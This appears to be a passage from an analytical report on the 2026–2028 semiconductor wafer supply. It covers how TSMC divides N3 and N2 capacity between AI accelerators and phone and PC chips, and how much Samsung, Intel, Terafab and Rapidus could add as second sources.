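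There is little public sign of large new prepayments for N3 or N2. TSMC's current liabilities rose in both the second and third quarters of 2026, but it attributed the increases mainly to items such as supplier bills, debt and dividends, not to customers' deposits. This is weak evidence, because long-term deposits would appear elsewhere in the accounts and a purchase commitment might not appear at all. Financing or investing in its customers or their customers would increase TSMC's exposure. Some chip designers do this, but when asked in July whether TSMC would, Wei said that it had not done so.

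Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk's SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Texas, is the closest case to a customer sharing the cost of capacity. *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the first phase involves more than $16.8 billion of planned investment. Musk said in early October that TSMC might sublease part of the complex. If TSMC did, his companies would bear some of the risk of the building standing empty, though TSMC might still have to pay for the tools.

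Wei confirmed the talks on 15 October. He said that TSMC would have to run any fab that came out of them, whereas Musk said that his own companies would build and operate Terafab, with TSMC only as a tenant.

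## Competition with smartphones and PCs for the same wafers

AI companies can still take N3 wafers from phones and PCs, but few will remain after 2027. In a March 2026 model, SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Phone makers have probably lost some N3 wafers already, although TSMC's total phone revenue is about the same as a year ago. Phone makers are also moving their best chips to N2, which frees N3 capacity for accelerators until those move to N2 too.

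### Consumer chips on N3

Phones and PCs accounted for most N3 demand before 2026. Chiam and colleagues list the main products as Apple's A17 to A19 processors for iPhones and M3 to M5 processors for Macs, Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite phone chips, MediaTek's Dimensity phone chips and some of its car and PC chips, and Intel's Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors. AMD also wants TSMC's advanced wafers for its consumer products and accelerators.

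New products are still arriving on the node. Samsung's latest folding phones use a version of the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, according to TechNews' *AI 晶片應用擴大，台積電 3 奈米版圖再延伸* (2026). The same article expects further N3 demand from Tesla's AI5 chip, which is due in mid-2027 and will go first into humanoid robots. (Tesla has also given Samsung a share of that chip's production.)

### How TSMC divides the wafers

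Customers now start working with TSMC at least two to three years before production, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). They choose a node, design a chip for it and forecast how many wafers they will need. A company whose products are already in TSMC's plans therefore has an advantage in getting wafers over one that arrives later with more money.

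TSMC also adjusts how it divides its wafers during a shortage. It told investors in July that it was working with customers to balance the supply of CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. A GPU rack also needs host processors, so extra GPU wafers are of little use without enough CPU wafers. Cloud companies, which usually buy chips from designers, have started asking TSMC directly for capacity.

Accounts differ on which customers get wafers first. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said, "We do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers." Chiam and colleagues wrote a month earlier that AI customers had clear priority over consumer electronics. Wccftech's *TSMC’s 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained* (2026) cites a Digitimes report that long-term, "loyal" customers came first. It adds that Intel and AMD received far less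 than the AI sector, and that designers of custom AI chips were also short of wafers.

These accounts are easier to reconcile if TSMC applies the same rules to every customer and those rules reward size and early commitment, which would favour Apple as well as Nvidia. In September 2026, supply-chain sources told Chen that those two companies still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity. A small AI chip designer may therefore be in a weaker position than the largest phone maker.

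SemiAnalysis argues that TSMC has reason to favour AI because AI has driven most of TSMC's growth and the AI labs' commitments show demand several years ahead. It also says accelerators bring in more revenue per chip because they have larger dies and more complex packaging. If TSMC charges by the wafer, larger dies alone don't increase its revenue per wafer, but packaging does. Advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025.

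TSMC also has reasons to keep its phone customers. They bring new chips every year, and their small dies suit a new node whose defect density is still high. They also make TSMC less dependent on AI. In July the analyst Jim Fontanelli suggested that TSMC's five largest customers were becoming more important to it than ever. Wei replied that this didn't worry him, because many new companies were entering the AI industry.

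### What the 11%, 60% and 86% figures measure

Epoch AI's estimate that accelerators used about 11% of advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025 seems to conflict with SemiAnalysis's figures. But the two measure different things:

| | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share | about 11% | just under 60%, then 86% |
| Period | 2024–25 | 2026, then 2027 |
| Wafers in the total | N3 and N5, worldwide | TSMC's N3 |
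| Chips counted as AI | Accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | All accelerators, host processors and network chips |
| Type of figure | Estimate of past use | Forecast from March 2026 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* and SemiAnalysis give similar estimates of TSMC's N3 output in 2025, about 1.28 million and 1.19 million wafers respectively, so the difference doesn't come from their estimates of total output.

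The share of leading-edge wafers used for AI depends on which process nodes are counted. Epoch AI's data imply that the world's foundries made about 2.2 million N3 wafers and 4.1 million N5 wafers in 2024 and 2025 together. Accelerators used 11% of these, or about 700,000 wafers. The same number would be 17% of N5 output alone, or 31% of N3 output alone. Moving every accelerator to N3 could therefore nearly triple accelerators' share of the nodes they use, without using more wafers.

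AI's use of wafers has also grown. If N3 output is about 2 million wafers in 2026, as estimated earlier, AI will use nearly 1.2 million of them. If TSMC also makes as many N5 wafers as it did in 2025, about 2.2 million, AI's N3 wafers will be about 28% of N3 and N5 output combined, not counting the Blackwells still made on N5. Some of the rise from 11% to 28% comes from including host processors and network chips, but probably not most of it.

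The forecast for 2027 implies a large loss for other customers. 정's capacity figures suggest about 2.4 million N3 wafers that year:

| N3 wafers (rough estimate) | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI | 1.18 million | 2.06 million | +0.88 million |
| Everyone else | 0.82 million | 0.34 million | −0.48 million |
| Total | 2.0 million | 2.4 million | +0.4 million |

More than half of AI's extra N3 wafers in 2027 would come from other customers, and the rest from new capacity. This estimate is rough because it combines SemiAnalysis's wafer shares with capacity figures from the press.

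### What an extra wafer is worth to each buyer

AI companies can afford to outbid other buyers for wafers because a wafer's cost is a small part of the price of the accelerators made from it. Epoch AI estimates that an N3 wafer costs about $20,000, with a likely range of $17,000 to $22,000. If a $20,000 wafer yields 14 accelerators that sell for $30,000 each, it accounts for less than 5% of their combined price.

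However, the same is true of expensive phones. A wafer that yields 579 phone chips is enough for $579,000 worth of phones at $1,000 each, so it costs about 3.5% of their price. What matters is how much profit a buyer would lose without the wafer. The profits below are invented, and they exclude the cost of the wafer itself:

| Buyer | Products per wafer | Assumed profit per product | Most it could pay for the wafer |
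|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accelerator designer | 14 | $15,000 | $210,000 |
| Maker of expensive phones that designs its own chips | 579 | $200 | $116,000 |
| Company that sells chips to phone makers | 579 | $60 | $35,000 |

In this example, the accelerator designer could pay six times as much for a wafer as the company that sells phone chips, but less than twice as much as the maker of expensive phones. If a wafer yielded only 6.5 accelerators, as SemiAnalysis's scenario implies for Rubin, the designer would need a profit of about $18,000 on each to match that phone maker. AI companies can therefore outbid Qualcomm or MediaTek much more easily than they can outbid Apple.

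TSMC doesn't auction its wafers, but a company that expects large profits can commit to buying more of them, and commit earlier, which probably helps it secure supply.

Phone makers free up N3 wafers only if they sell fewer N3 phones, return to an older node or move to N2. A company that delays a new N3 chip and keeps selling last year's N3 chip needs about as many wafers as before. Keeping cheaper phones on N5-family chips prevents extra demand for N3 without reducing existing demand.

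### Phone demand in 2026

In March, Chiam and colleagues thought phones were the segment most likely to free up wafers. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had placed orders expecting phone sales to grow by a few per cent, but rising memory prices were making phones more expensive, and SemiAnalysis saw signs of a decline of just over 10%.

Its main forecast for consumer devices was a fall of 10–15%. If the 437,000 N3 wafers it expected phones to use in 2026 fell by the same percentage, 44,000 to 66,000 wafers would become available, which would increase AI's N3 supply by about 4–6%.

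The actual release was probably smaller, because TSMC's phone chips go mainly into expensive phones, whose buyers care less about memory prices. In January, Wei said TSMC's phone customers had not changed their behaviour. In April, he said the phone and PC market had weakened slightly, but expensive phones were still doing better. In July and October, TSMC again warned that component prices were hurting consumer markets.

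TSMC's revenue shows how phones have fared against high-performance computing (HPC):

| Quarter | Total revenue | HPC share | HPC revenue | Phone share | Phone revenue | Phone change from previous quarter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q3 2025 | $33.1 billion | 57% | $18.9 billion | about 30% | about $10 billion | +19% |
| Q4 2025 | $33.7 billion | 55% | $18.5 billion | 32% | $10.8 billion | +11% |
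| Q1 2026 | $35.9 billion | 61% | $21.9 billion | 26% | $9.3 billion | −11% |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2 billion | 66% | $26.5 billion | 22% | $8.8 billion | −4% |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7 billion | 68% | $31.8 billion | 21% | $9.8 billion | +10% |

(The shares and quarterly changes come from TSMC's calls, except for the phone share in Q3 2025, which is calculated from the following quarter. The dollar amounts for HPC and phones are calculated from rounded shares, so they don't match TSMC's percentage changes exactly.)

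Phones' share of TSMC's revenue fell from about 30% to 21% over the year because HPC revenue grew by 68% while phone revenue hardly changed.

The 10% rise in the third quarter of 2026 is weak evidence that phone makers were getting more wafers. Phone chip sales usually rise in that quarter, ahead of the autumn launches, and TSMC (2025) reported a 19% rise in the same quarter a year earlier. Part of the 2026 rise may also reflect higher prices rather than more wafers. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) had forecast that N3 prices would rise in the second half of the year.

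N2 may account for the whole rise in phone revenue, which was about $1 billion between the second and third quarters. Over the same period, N2 revenue rose by roughly $2 billion, from 3% to 8% of wafer revenue. If half of that increase came from phone chips, phone revenue from all other nodes didn't grow, though it normally does in the third quarter. Phone makers are therefore probably buying fewer N3 wafers than a year ago, partly because they have begun to move to N2.

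The effect on PCs is harder to see because TSMC counts PC processors as HPC, together with accelerators, server processors and network chips. Accelerators brought in less than 20% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, while HPC as a whole brought in 58%. HPC revenue is growing so fast that it could hide a sharp fall in PC chip revenue.

The extra N3 capacity for Amazon's Annapurna that Chen reported in September was part of a wider change in TSMC's allocations after customers' orders and supply arrangements changed. The article's headline also mentions MediaTek and Google's TPU, but it doesn't show whether their allocations rose or fell. A cut for MediaTek wouldn't necessarily mean fewer phone chips, because the company also designs AI chips for cloud customers.

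### The move to N2

Phone-chip companies moved their flagship products to N2 in 2026 mainly to escape the crowded N3 lines and get more supply, and secondarily to make faster chips, according to Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*. SemiAnalysis had expected this in March, saying that the companies already planned to move and that the N3 shortage was making them do so sooner.

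Moving phone chips to N2 could free many N3 wafers. SemiAnalysis's figure of 437,000 phone wafers for 2026 works out to about 36,000 a month. Moving all of that production would use roughly a third of the 100,000 N2 wafers a month that TSMC can probably start by the end of the year. TSMC expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, so phones should have enough room if accelerators don't take most of the increase.

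But phone makers are unlikely to move all their chips to N2. *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* (Liu, 2026) reported in September that N2 was itself short of capacity, so phone-chip companies might keep dividing their products between N2 and older nodes through 2027. Some of the chips that stay on older nodes will probably use N3.

That makes SemiAnalysis's 86% look somewhat high. By the estimate above, it would require other customers to give up about 480,000 N3 wafers in 2027. Moving every phone chip off N3 would release only 437,000, so makers of PCs and other products would have to give up the rest. If a quarter of the phone wafers stayed, those makers would have to give up about 150,000 of their roughly 380,000 wafers, which could happen if TSMC turned down their orders or PC sales fell sharply. A share of around 80% would require other customers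 to give up about 340,000 wafers, and phone makers could free almost all of those by moving three-quarters of their N3 production to other nodes.

The move to N2 also takes cleanroom space and EUV machines that could have been used to make more N3 wafers. TSMC said in January that each unit of N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3 capacity. Phone makers that move to N2 free up N3 capacity, but TSMC has to spend more to supply them.

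Accelerators are already following phones to N2. AMD uses the node for the MI400's compute dies, and SemiAnalysis expects AI chips to move there after N3. TSMC planned to start volume production of A16, an N2-family node intended for certain HPC chips, in late 2026. According to Wccftech, Nvidia has exclusive access to A16. If A16 shares production lines with the rest of the family, Nvidia's orders will compete directly with phone makers'.

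The relief is therefore likely to be greatest in 2027, when many phone chips will have left N3 and most accelerators will still be on it. After that, AI companies and phone makers will increasingly compete for N2.

### How much AI companies can still take

As noted earlier, AI companies gain less from displacing other buyers as their own share of a line grows. On N3, the possible gains shrink quickly:

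| AI's share of N3 | Gain from taking half of the rest | Gain from taking all of the rest |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 59% (2026 forecast) | 35% | 69% |
| 80% | 13% | 25% |
| 86% (2027 forecast) | 8% | 16% |

Moving all of the remaining wafers to accelerators isn't realistic. Some will be for Apple, whose size and long relationship with TSMC protect it. Others will be for general-purpose server processors, which AI agents also use. TSMC says it can't tell which of the server processors it makes are for AI, so moving "non-AI" wafers to accelerators could leave AI data centres short of CPUs.

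At SemiAnalysis's figure for AI's share of N3 wafers in 2027, even taking half of the remaining wafers would raise AI's supply by only 8%. TSMC would add more by increasing N3 output by 10% and giving AI the same share. An accelerator designer that wanted many more N3 wafers would have to take them from another accelerator designer, which would do little to increase the total number of accelerators.

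## Samsung and Intel as second sources

AI companies that can't get more N3 wafers from TSMC can try Samsung or Intel, but neither will have much capacity to offer before 2028. By a rough estimate, those two and some newer entrants will start the equivalent of 65,000 TSMC wafers for outside customers in 2027, less than 2% of what TSMC will make on N3 and N2. They could start about 360,000 in 2028. Most of these wafers will probably become car chips, server processors and supporting dies, because large accelerator dies need a much lower defect density than Samsung seems to have reached at 2nm.

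### Moving a design to another foundry

A chip design has two parts. One is a description, in code, of what the circuits do. The other is the physical layout, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire. The code can go to another foundry almost unchanged, but engineers have to redo the layout, and the new foundry then has to learn to make it:

1. The designer learns the new foundry's design rules, which set the minimum widths, the spacing and the permitted shapes on each layer. A layout that obeys TSMC's rules will break some of Samsung's.
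2. Engineers rebuild the layout from the new foundry's library of standard circuits, the small building blocks for basic operations. These differ from TSMC's in size, speed and power use, so the engineers have to check again that every signal arrives on time.
3. The designer replaces the blocks it licenses from other companies, such as the circuits that connect a chip to HBM. Many of these are partly analogue and depend on the exact electrical behaviour of the transistors, so their suppliers have to redesign them for each process.
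4. The foundry makes test chips with the riskiest circuits. The designer then finishes the full layout, a milestone called tape-out, and the foundry makes masks, wafers and samples from it. The customer tests the samples before approving mass production.
5. Engineers at the foundry track down the causes of defects until enough dies work for the chip to be worth selling.
6. The foundry provides production lines, which it may first have to build.

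If a wafer takes 13 weeks to make and testing takes another four, each round of samples takes about four months. A serious fault requires new masks and a second round.

Tesla has done much of this with AI5, its next chip for cars and robots. Elon Musk wrote in April 2026 that Tesla had taped out the design for both Samsung and TSMC (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). He said the two versions would differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently". Samsung then adapted the design to its own process, and in July one of its engineers announced that the Samsung version had reached tape-out, in a post he later deleted.

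Designers care about these costs even when they stay with one foundry. TSMC told investors in July that the design rules of A13, a later variant of A14, would be compatible with A14's so that customers could easily reuse their circuit blocks. Designers who move to Samsung or Intel do not get this compatibility.

The work also needs experienced engineers, and Samsung is short of them. *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows* (Wang, 2026) reported that the company might hire another firm to lay out some or all of a die for a future Google TPU, because 2nm orders had stretched its own staff. ("Back-end design" here means layout, not packaging.) The shortage of engineers may therefore delay a new customer before wafer capacity does.

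### Wei's estimate of five years

In July 2026 the Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan asked TSMC about competition from Samsung and Intel. Wei replied that the whole process of changing foundries takes about five years.

TSMC benefits if customers believe this, because they will see less point in trying. Wei has also openly dismissed Samsung, telling reporters in June that it had set a goal 20 years ago of catching up with TSMC within ten years, and calling that goal "totally a pipe dream", according to Wang in the Taipei Times.

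Several actual schedules are shorter than five years:

| Case | Starting point | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Customers joining a node at TSMC | Start of joint work | – | at least 2–3 years |
| Tesla's AI6 at Samsung | Contract in July 2025 | Planned for late 2027 | about 2.5 years |
| Samsung's first Taylor factory | Construction began in 2022 | Planned for 2027 | about 5 years |
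| Samsung's second Taylor factory | Construction due to begin in November 2026 | Planned for 2030 | 3–4 years |

Tesla's AI6 chip is the best counterexample, though Tesla had already worked with Samsung, which makes its current AI4 chip. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* reports that a delayed engineering run on Samsung's 2nm line set AI6 back by around six months. Without that delay, Tesla would have waited only about two years.

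The difference lies mostly in the last of the six steps. A customer that joins a process already in production, at a foundry with free lines, can probably get chips in two to three years. Five years is more realistic if the foundry also has to develop the process or build the factory. Samsung had free lines until recently, so the shorter estimate applied to its customers, but it will apply to fewer as those lines fill.

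A chip designer that starts talks with Samsung or Intel at the end of 2026 should expect volume production in 2029, or in late 2028 if it already knows the process. A designer that started in 2025 could have chips in 2027.

### Samsung's production lines

Samsung has almost no spare capacity left. In August, *Samsung Foundry's 4nm production fully booked through next year* (Shaik, 2026) reported that its factories had been running at around 70–80% of capacity and that the company wanted to fill them by the end of the year. Customers had already booked all of its 4nm output until the end of 2027, so Samsung was offering 5nm instead. According to *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동* (권, 2026), Samsung said on its October earnings call that it expected 2027 demand to be well above capacity across its processes at 8nm and below, and utilisation to exceed 100%.

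| Samsung process | Status in late 2026 | Scope for new AI orders |
|---|---|---|
| 4nm | In mass production; sold out through 2027 | Little until Samsung adds lines |
| 3nm | In production, but not among the nodes Samsung plans to expand | Little |
| 2nm, South Korea | First generation in mass production since 2025; second-generation phone chip due in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Some, depending on yield |
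| 2nm, Taylor, Texas | Trial runs due in December 2026 | Most of Samsung's new capacity, from late 2027 |

Samsung's 4nm lines are comparable to TSMC's N5 family rather than N3, but they can still relieve the N3 shortage. If a customer moves an order for 10,000 N5 wafers to Samsung, TSMC could convert the freed tools and make about 7,000 N3 wafers, under the earlier assumptions about EUV exposures. Few customers can do this now because the 4nm lines are full. Samsung also uses these lines to make the base dies for its own HBM, which leaves less capacity for outside customers. Those dies were one reason its foundry results improved in the third quarter.

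Taylor matters most for new supply because Samsung is aiming for around 50,000 wafer starts a month there, according to Tom's Hardware. That would be about half of TSMC's N2 capacity at the end of 2026. But Samsung has a poor record of meeting its dates for the factory. It began construction in 2022 and planned to open the factory in the second half of 2024, but work stalled, reportedly because Samsung had no committed customers for it and was having trouble with yield.

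Reports conflict on whether production has begun at Samsung's Texas fab. In September, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) described an early start to fill Tesla's orders. In November, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* cited a Korea Herald report that Samsung was still installing equipment and might begin trial runs in the second half of December. The later account is more convincing because a Samsung spokesperson had said in October that the factory would be fully operational by the end of the year, and the company has said separately that production will ramp up in 2027. Any production in September was probably limited to test wafers.

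### What Samsung's yields mean for large dies

Published yield figures for Samsung's 2nm process are close together. Tom's Hardware put the yield near 55% in August, below what Samsung needs to make a profit on advanced nodes. Nam wrote in July that the market assumed more than 60%. Neither figure comes from Samsung or includes a die size, and yield depends heavily on die size.

Suppose that 55% is the yield of a 100 mm² phone chip. Under the Poisson formula, that implies about 0.6 defects per cm², six times the density assumed earlier for a mature TSMC node. The table shows what the same process would do with larger dies:

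| Die area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Samsung at 55% for 100 mm², random defects | Samsung at 55% for 100 mm², strongly clustered defects |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 mm² | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| 200 mm² | 82% | 30% | 35% |
| 400 mm² | 67% | 9% | 17% |
| 800 mm² | 45% | 1% | 7% |

(The last column uses the negative binomial formula with α = 2.)

For phone chips, a Samsung wafer would be worth 0.6 of a TSMC wafer. It would yield at most four or five flawless 800 mm² accelerator dies, compared with 29 at the lower defect density. Salvage would help, but a die with about five defects is hard to save. The process is better than this if the 55% figure comes from a larger chip, and worse if it comes from a smaller one.

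Yields on a new process usually improve quickly, and Samsung's may be much higher by late 2027. Until then, small and medium-sized dies are the sensible products to move to Samsung's 2nm lines.

### Signed orders and reported talks at Samsung

The orders that Samsung has won or is reportedly discussing mostly fit that pattern:

| Customer | Product | Samsung process | Status in early December 2026 |
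|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | AI6 | 2nm | Signed; production planned for second half of 2027 |
| Tesla | AI5, also at TSMC | 2nm | Taped out in July |
| Nvidia | Groq 3 LPU | 4nm | Samsung is the manufacturer |
| Google | Input-output die for a future TPU | 2nm | Reported plans |
| Amazon and Google | Graviton 6 and Axion 3 server processors | 2nm | Reported talks; volume from 2028 |
| Broadcom | Unknown | 2nm | Possible order |
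| Anthropic | Its own AI chip | Unknown | Reported possibility |

Tesla is by far the largest publicly known customer for the 2nm lines. Its AI6 contract is worth $16.5 billion and runs through 2033. If Samsung charges $20,000 a wafer, the figure used earlier for N3, the contract covers 825,000 wafers. Spread over the six years from 2028 to 2033, that is about 11,500 wafers a month, or 23% of the 50,000 planned for Taylor. Samsung would still need other large customers to justify building that much capacity.

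TSMC also has a share of the production of both Tesla chips, AI5 and AI6, which Chiam and colleagues described in March as "dual-tracked" between the two foundries. This protects Tesla if Taylor is late, which it may well be. If the wafers take 13 weeks and packaging and testing take about a month, Taylor would have to start AI5 wafers by about February 2027 to deliver chips by the end of June. That is only two months after its trial runs begin. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) argued in October that both the AI5 schedule and Broadcom's possible order depended on yields at Taylor.

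Nvidia came to Samsung much more quickly because it licensed technology from Groq, a start-up that was already working with Samsung on a 4nm chip, and so didn't have to move one of its own GPUs. Chiam and colleagues reported in March that Samsung had entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, and the known product is the Groq 3 LPU. Samsung told investors in October that it would begin mass production of a 4nm AI processor in the fourth quarter for a large customer, which it didn't name. The LPU would fit that description. The chip shows that Samsung can make large AI dies on a mature process, but it is weak evidence about Samsung's 2nm lines, and Nvidia has announced no plan to move its main GPUs there.

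Google seems to be dividing one accelerator between two foundries. In June, TechNews' *消息指台積電持續生產 Google TPU 邏輯核心，三星 2 奈米則代工元件* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Google was discussing a TPU code-named Icefish. TSMC would keep making the part that does the computing, and Samsung would make other components at 2nm. This is probably the chip whose input-output die Samsung's engineers were struggling to find time for in July. A smaller die tolerates more defects, so it suits Samsung's process. But the benefit is limited because each TPU would still need as much compute silicon from TSMC.

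As AI agents raise demand for CPUs, moving server CPUs to Samsung would free more TSMC wafers for accelerators. At the end of November, TecStudio's *Samsung pode fabricar CPUs de 2 nm para Amazon e Google* (2026) reported that Samsung was competing to make Amazon's next Graviton and Google's next Axion chips, with volume orders starting only in 2028. On 2 December, Lee's *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (2026) described Amazon and Google as still considering the move.

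TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* cites a Nikkei Asia report that Samsung had either received orders from Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and the Chinese carmaker BYD or was negotiating with them. This list can't be converted into a number of wafers because it combines orders with negotiations. Samsung's statement that its number of 2nm projects will more than double in 2026 is also hard to convert, because it counts designs, some of which will need very few wafers.

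### Intel's 18A and 14A

Intel has one outside customer under contract for wafers from its 18A generation. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the deal on 18 November 2026 without naming the customer. Pushkar Ranade, the company's technology chief, then said the customer would use 18A-P, an improved version of the process (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*).

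18A-P entered risk production in June, meaning Intel was making early wafers to check that the process and products were stable. Full-scale production will begin in 2027, according to *인텔 "1.8나노급 18A-P 공정, 외부 고객사 확보"* (권, 2026). *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026) points out that Intel has disclosed neither the size of the outside customer's order nor its production date. The contract shows that the customer trusts the process enough to commit to it, but the order could be for a few hundred wafers a month or many thousands.

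Everything else about outside customers is speculation. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, suggested Nvidia, Apple or one of the big cloud companies that design their own chips as possible customers. He said Amazon, Microsoft and Google were struggling to get enough CPU capacity from TSMC, according to 快科技's *英特尔代工业务迎来关键里程碑！* (2026). If he is right, Intel's first product for an outside customer could be a server processor, like the chips that Amazon and Google are reportedly discussing with Samsung.

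Intel's own processors will probably take most of its capacity. Intel already makes Panther Lake on 18A and said in October that it would start using 18A-P in its products by the end of the year. It also sells server processors, so the CPU demand that leads cloud companies to look for wafers also increases Intel's need for its own wafers.

Intel's use of 18A for its own PC processors can still help AI companies. Some of its earlier PC processors use TSMC's N3, so each chip Intel makes on 18A instead leaves more N3 capacity for other customers. But Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan said in June that the company would continue to send advanced chips to TSMC, according to the Taipei Times.

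Intel's next node, 14A, is unlikely to add many wafers by 2028. In July 2025 the company warned investors that it might pause or cancel 14A if it couldn't find a significant outside customer. The November contract is for 18A-P, so it doesn't meet that condition.

Intel also sells packaging, which news reports often mention together with its wafer business. On the day Tan announced the 18A-P contract, Microsoft became the first company publicly named as using EMIB, Intel's advanced packaging method, for chips of its own design. The two deals are separate. EMIB joins finished dies, which can come from TSMC, so it relieves a shortage of packaging but not of wafers. Wei welcomed EMIB in July, telling analysts that extra packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers.

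### Government backing as a reason to order

Some customers may order from Intel for political reasons. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, and Chiam and colleagues expected any company that moved work there to earn goodwill in Washington. For a chip designer that depends on export licences or fears tariffs, that goodwill could be worth more than the cost of a second design.

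An order placed for political reasons can be small, because the designer gets much of the political benefit from announcing the contract, while each additional wafer brings the usual risks of an unfamiliar process. The undisclosed volume of Intel's order therefore matters more than the fact that Intel has a customer. There is no evidence that politics motivated this order, and the CPU shortage would be a sufficient reason for it.

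Samsung's experience in Texas suggests that subsidies alone don't bring in customers. Tom's Hardware reports that the federal government cut its award from up to $6.4 billion to up to $4.745 billion when Samsung reduced the project's scope, and that Texas added about $250 million. Together, these subsidies would cover about 13% of the more than $37 billion that Samsung plans to invest under the federal agreement. Construction at Taylor stalled despite the promise of federal money, and the plant lacked a large customer until Tesla signed a contract.

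Public money can still help a foundry survive the years before its yields are good. Samsung's foundry earns about one-eleventh of TSMC's revenue, but record profits from Samsung's memory business can also cover its losses. In July, TSMC's C.C. Wei acknowledged the advantages of public money and memory profits, but said that technology, manufacturing and customer trust mattered more. Although TSMC has an obvious interest in saying so, the history of Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, supports him.

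### Terafab and Rapidus

Terafab, the factory complex that Musk's companies plan in Texas, might not be a second source. Wei told analysts in October that TSMC's talks with Musk's companies could lead to different forms of cooperation, but only if TSMC runs the factory.

If Musk accepts that condition and TSMC installs one of its existing processes, designers could probably use Terafab without redoing their layouts. That would save customers years but leave them just as dependent on TSMC. If Musk's companies run the factory themselves, they will have to develop or license a process and then go through all the steps that Samsung and Intel are still working on. Either way, a factory takes two to three years to build and then needs time to ramp up, so Terafab is unlikely to supply many wafers before 2029.

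Rapidus, backed by the Japanese government, is closer to production. It is building a 2nm factory in Hokkaido with technology from IBM and aims to start volume production in 2027. It has never manufactured chips commercially, and it has to win customers, help them with their designs and raise its yield at the same time. Even if the factory opens on schedule, it will produce few wafers at first.

### How many wafers the alternatives could add

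To compare these suppliers with TSMC, their wafers have to be adjusted for yield and density:

**TSMC-equivalent wafers = wafers started for outside customers × relative yield × relative density**

Relative yield is the share of dies that work, divided by the share that would work at TSMC. Relative density is the number of transistors per unit of area, divided by the number for N3. If a foundry starts 10,000 wafers with a relative yield of 65% and a relative density of 90%, they are equivalent to 10,000 × 0.65 × 0.9 = 5,850 TSMC wafers.

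Samsung's target of 50,000 wafers a month at Taylor is the only capacity figure below with a published basis, and the rest are assumptions. For 2027, Taylor is assumed to begin volume production in July and rise steadily to 10,000, 16,000 or 24,000 wafers a month by December. The highest figure is generous, since one of TSMC's N2 plants was at 20,000 wafers a month in late July 2026, about nine months after N2 entered volume production.

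| Average monthly starts for outside customers | 2027 low | 2027 middle | 2027 high | 2028 low | 2028 middle | 2028 high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Samsung 2nm, Taylor | 2,500 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 | 45,000 |
| Samsung 2nm, South Korea | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Intel 18A-P | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Terafab and Rapidus | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
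| **Total per month** | **4,500** | **9,000** | **18,000** | **21,000** | **42,000** | **80,000** |
| Total per year | 54,000 | 108,000 | 216,000 | 252,000 | 504,000 | 960,000 |
| Relative yield | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Relative density | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **TSMC-equivalent wafers per year** | **about 20,000** | **about 65,000** | **about 175,000** | **about 120,000** | **about 360,000** | **about 860,000** |

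The earlier estimates suggest that TSMC will make about 4 million N3 and N2 wafers in 2027. Samsung and Intel would add 0.5–4% to that, with a middle case equal to about ten days of N3 production. If TSMC averages 225,000 N3 wafers and 195,000 N2 wafers a month in 2028, it will make about 5 million that year. Samsung and Intel would add 2–17% to that, with 7% in the middle case.

The high cases are unlikely because they require every supplier to do well at once. The ranges apply only to small and medium-sized dies. For 800 mm² dies at Samsung's reported 2nm yields, the equivalent for 2027 would be close to zero.

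Some of these wafers won't help AI data centres even indirectly. In the middle case for 2028, Tesla's AI6 would take nearly half of Taylor's output at the rate its contract implies. TSMC might otherwise have received that order, but making AI6 at Taylor doesn't free any wafers that TSMC is using today. Making server processors at Samsung or Intel is more useful, because each one can leave space for accelerator dies on TSMC's N3 or N2.

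The supply will also arrive later than the table shows, because the table counts wafers when they enter the factory. Taylor would start most of its 2027 wafers in the last quarter, and the chips made from them would reach customers in 2028.

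## Whether wafers, packaging or memory sets the limit

Samsung and Intel can do little to relieve a shortage of TSMC wafers in 2027, but that shortage limits accelerator output only if neither packaging nor memory is scarcer. For 2026, the three inputs are too close to rank using public figures. Memory was tight enough that even unlimited N3 wafers would probably have at most doubled output of N3 accelerators. In 2027, wafers and memory are each more likely to be the limit than packaging, which has more alternative suppliers.

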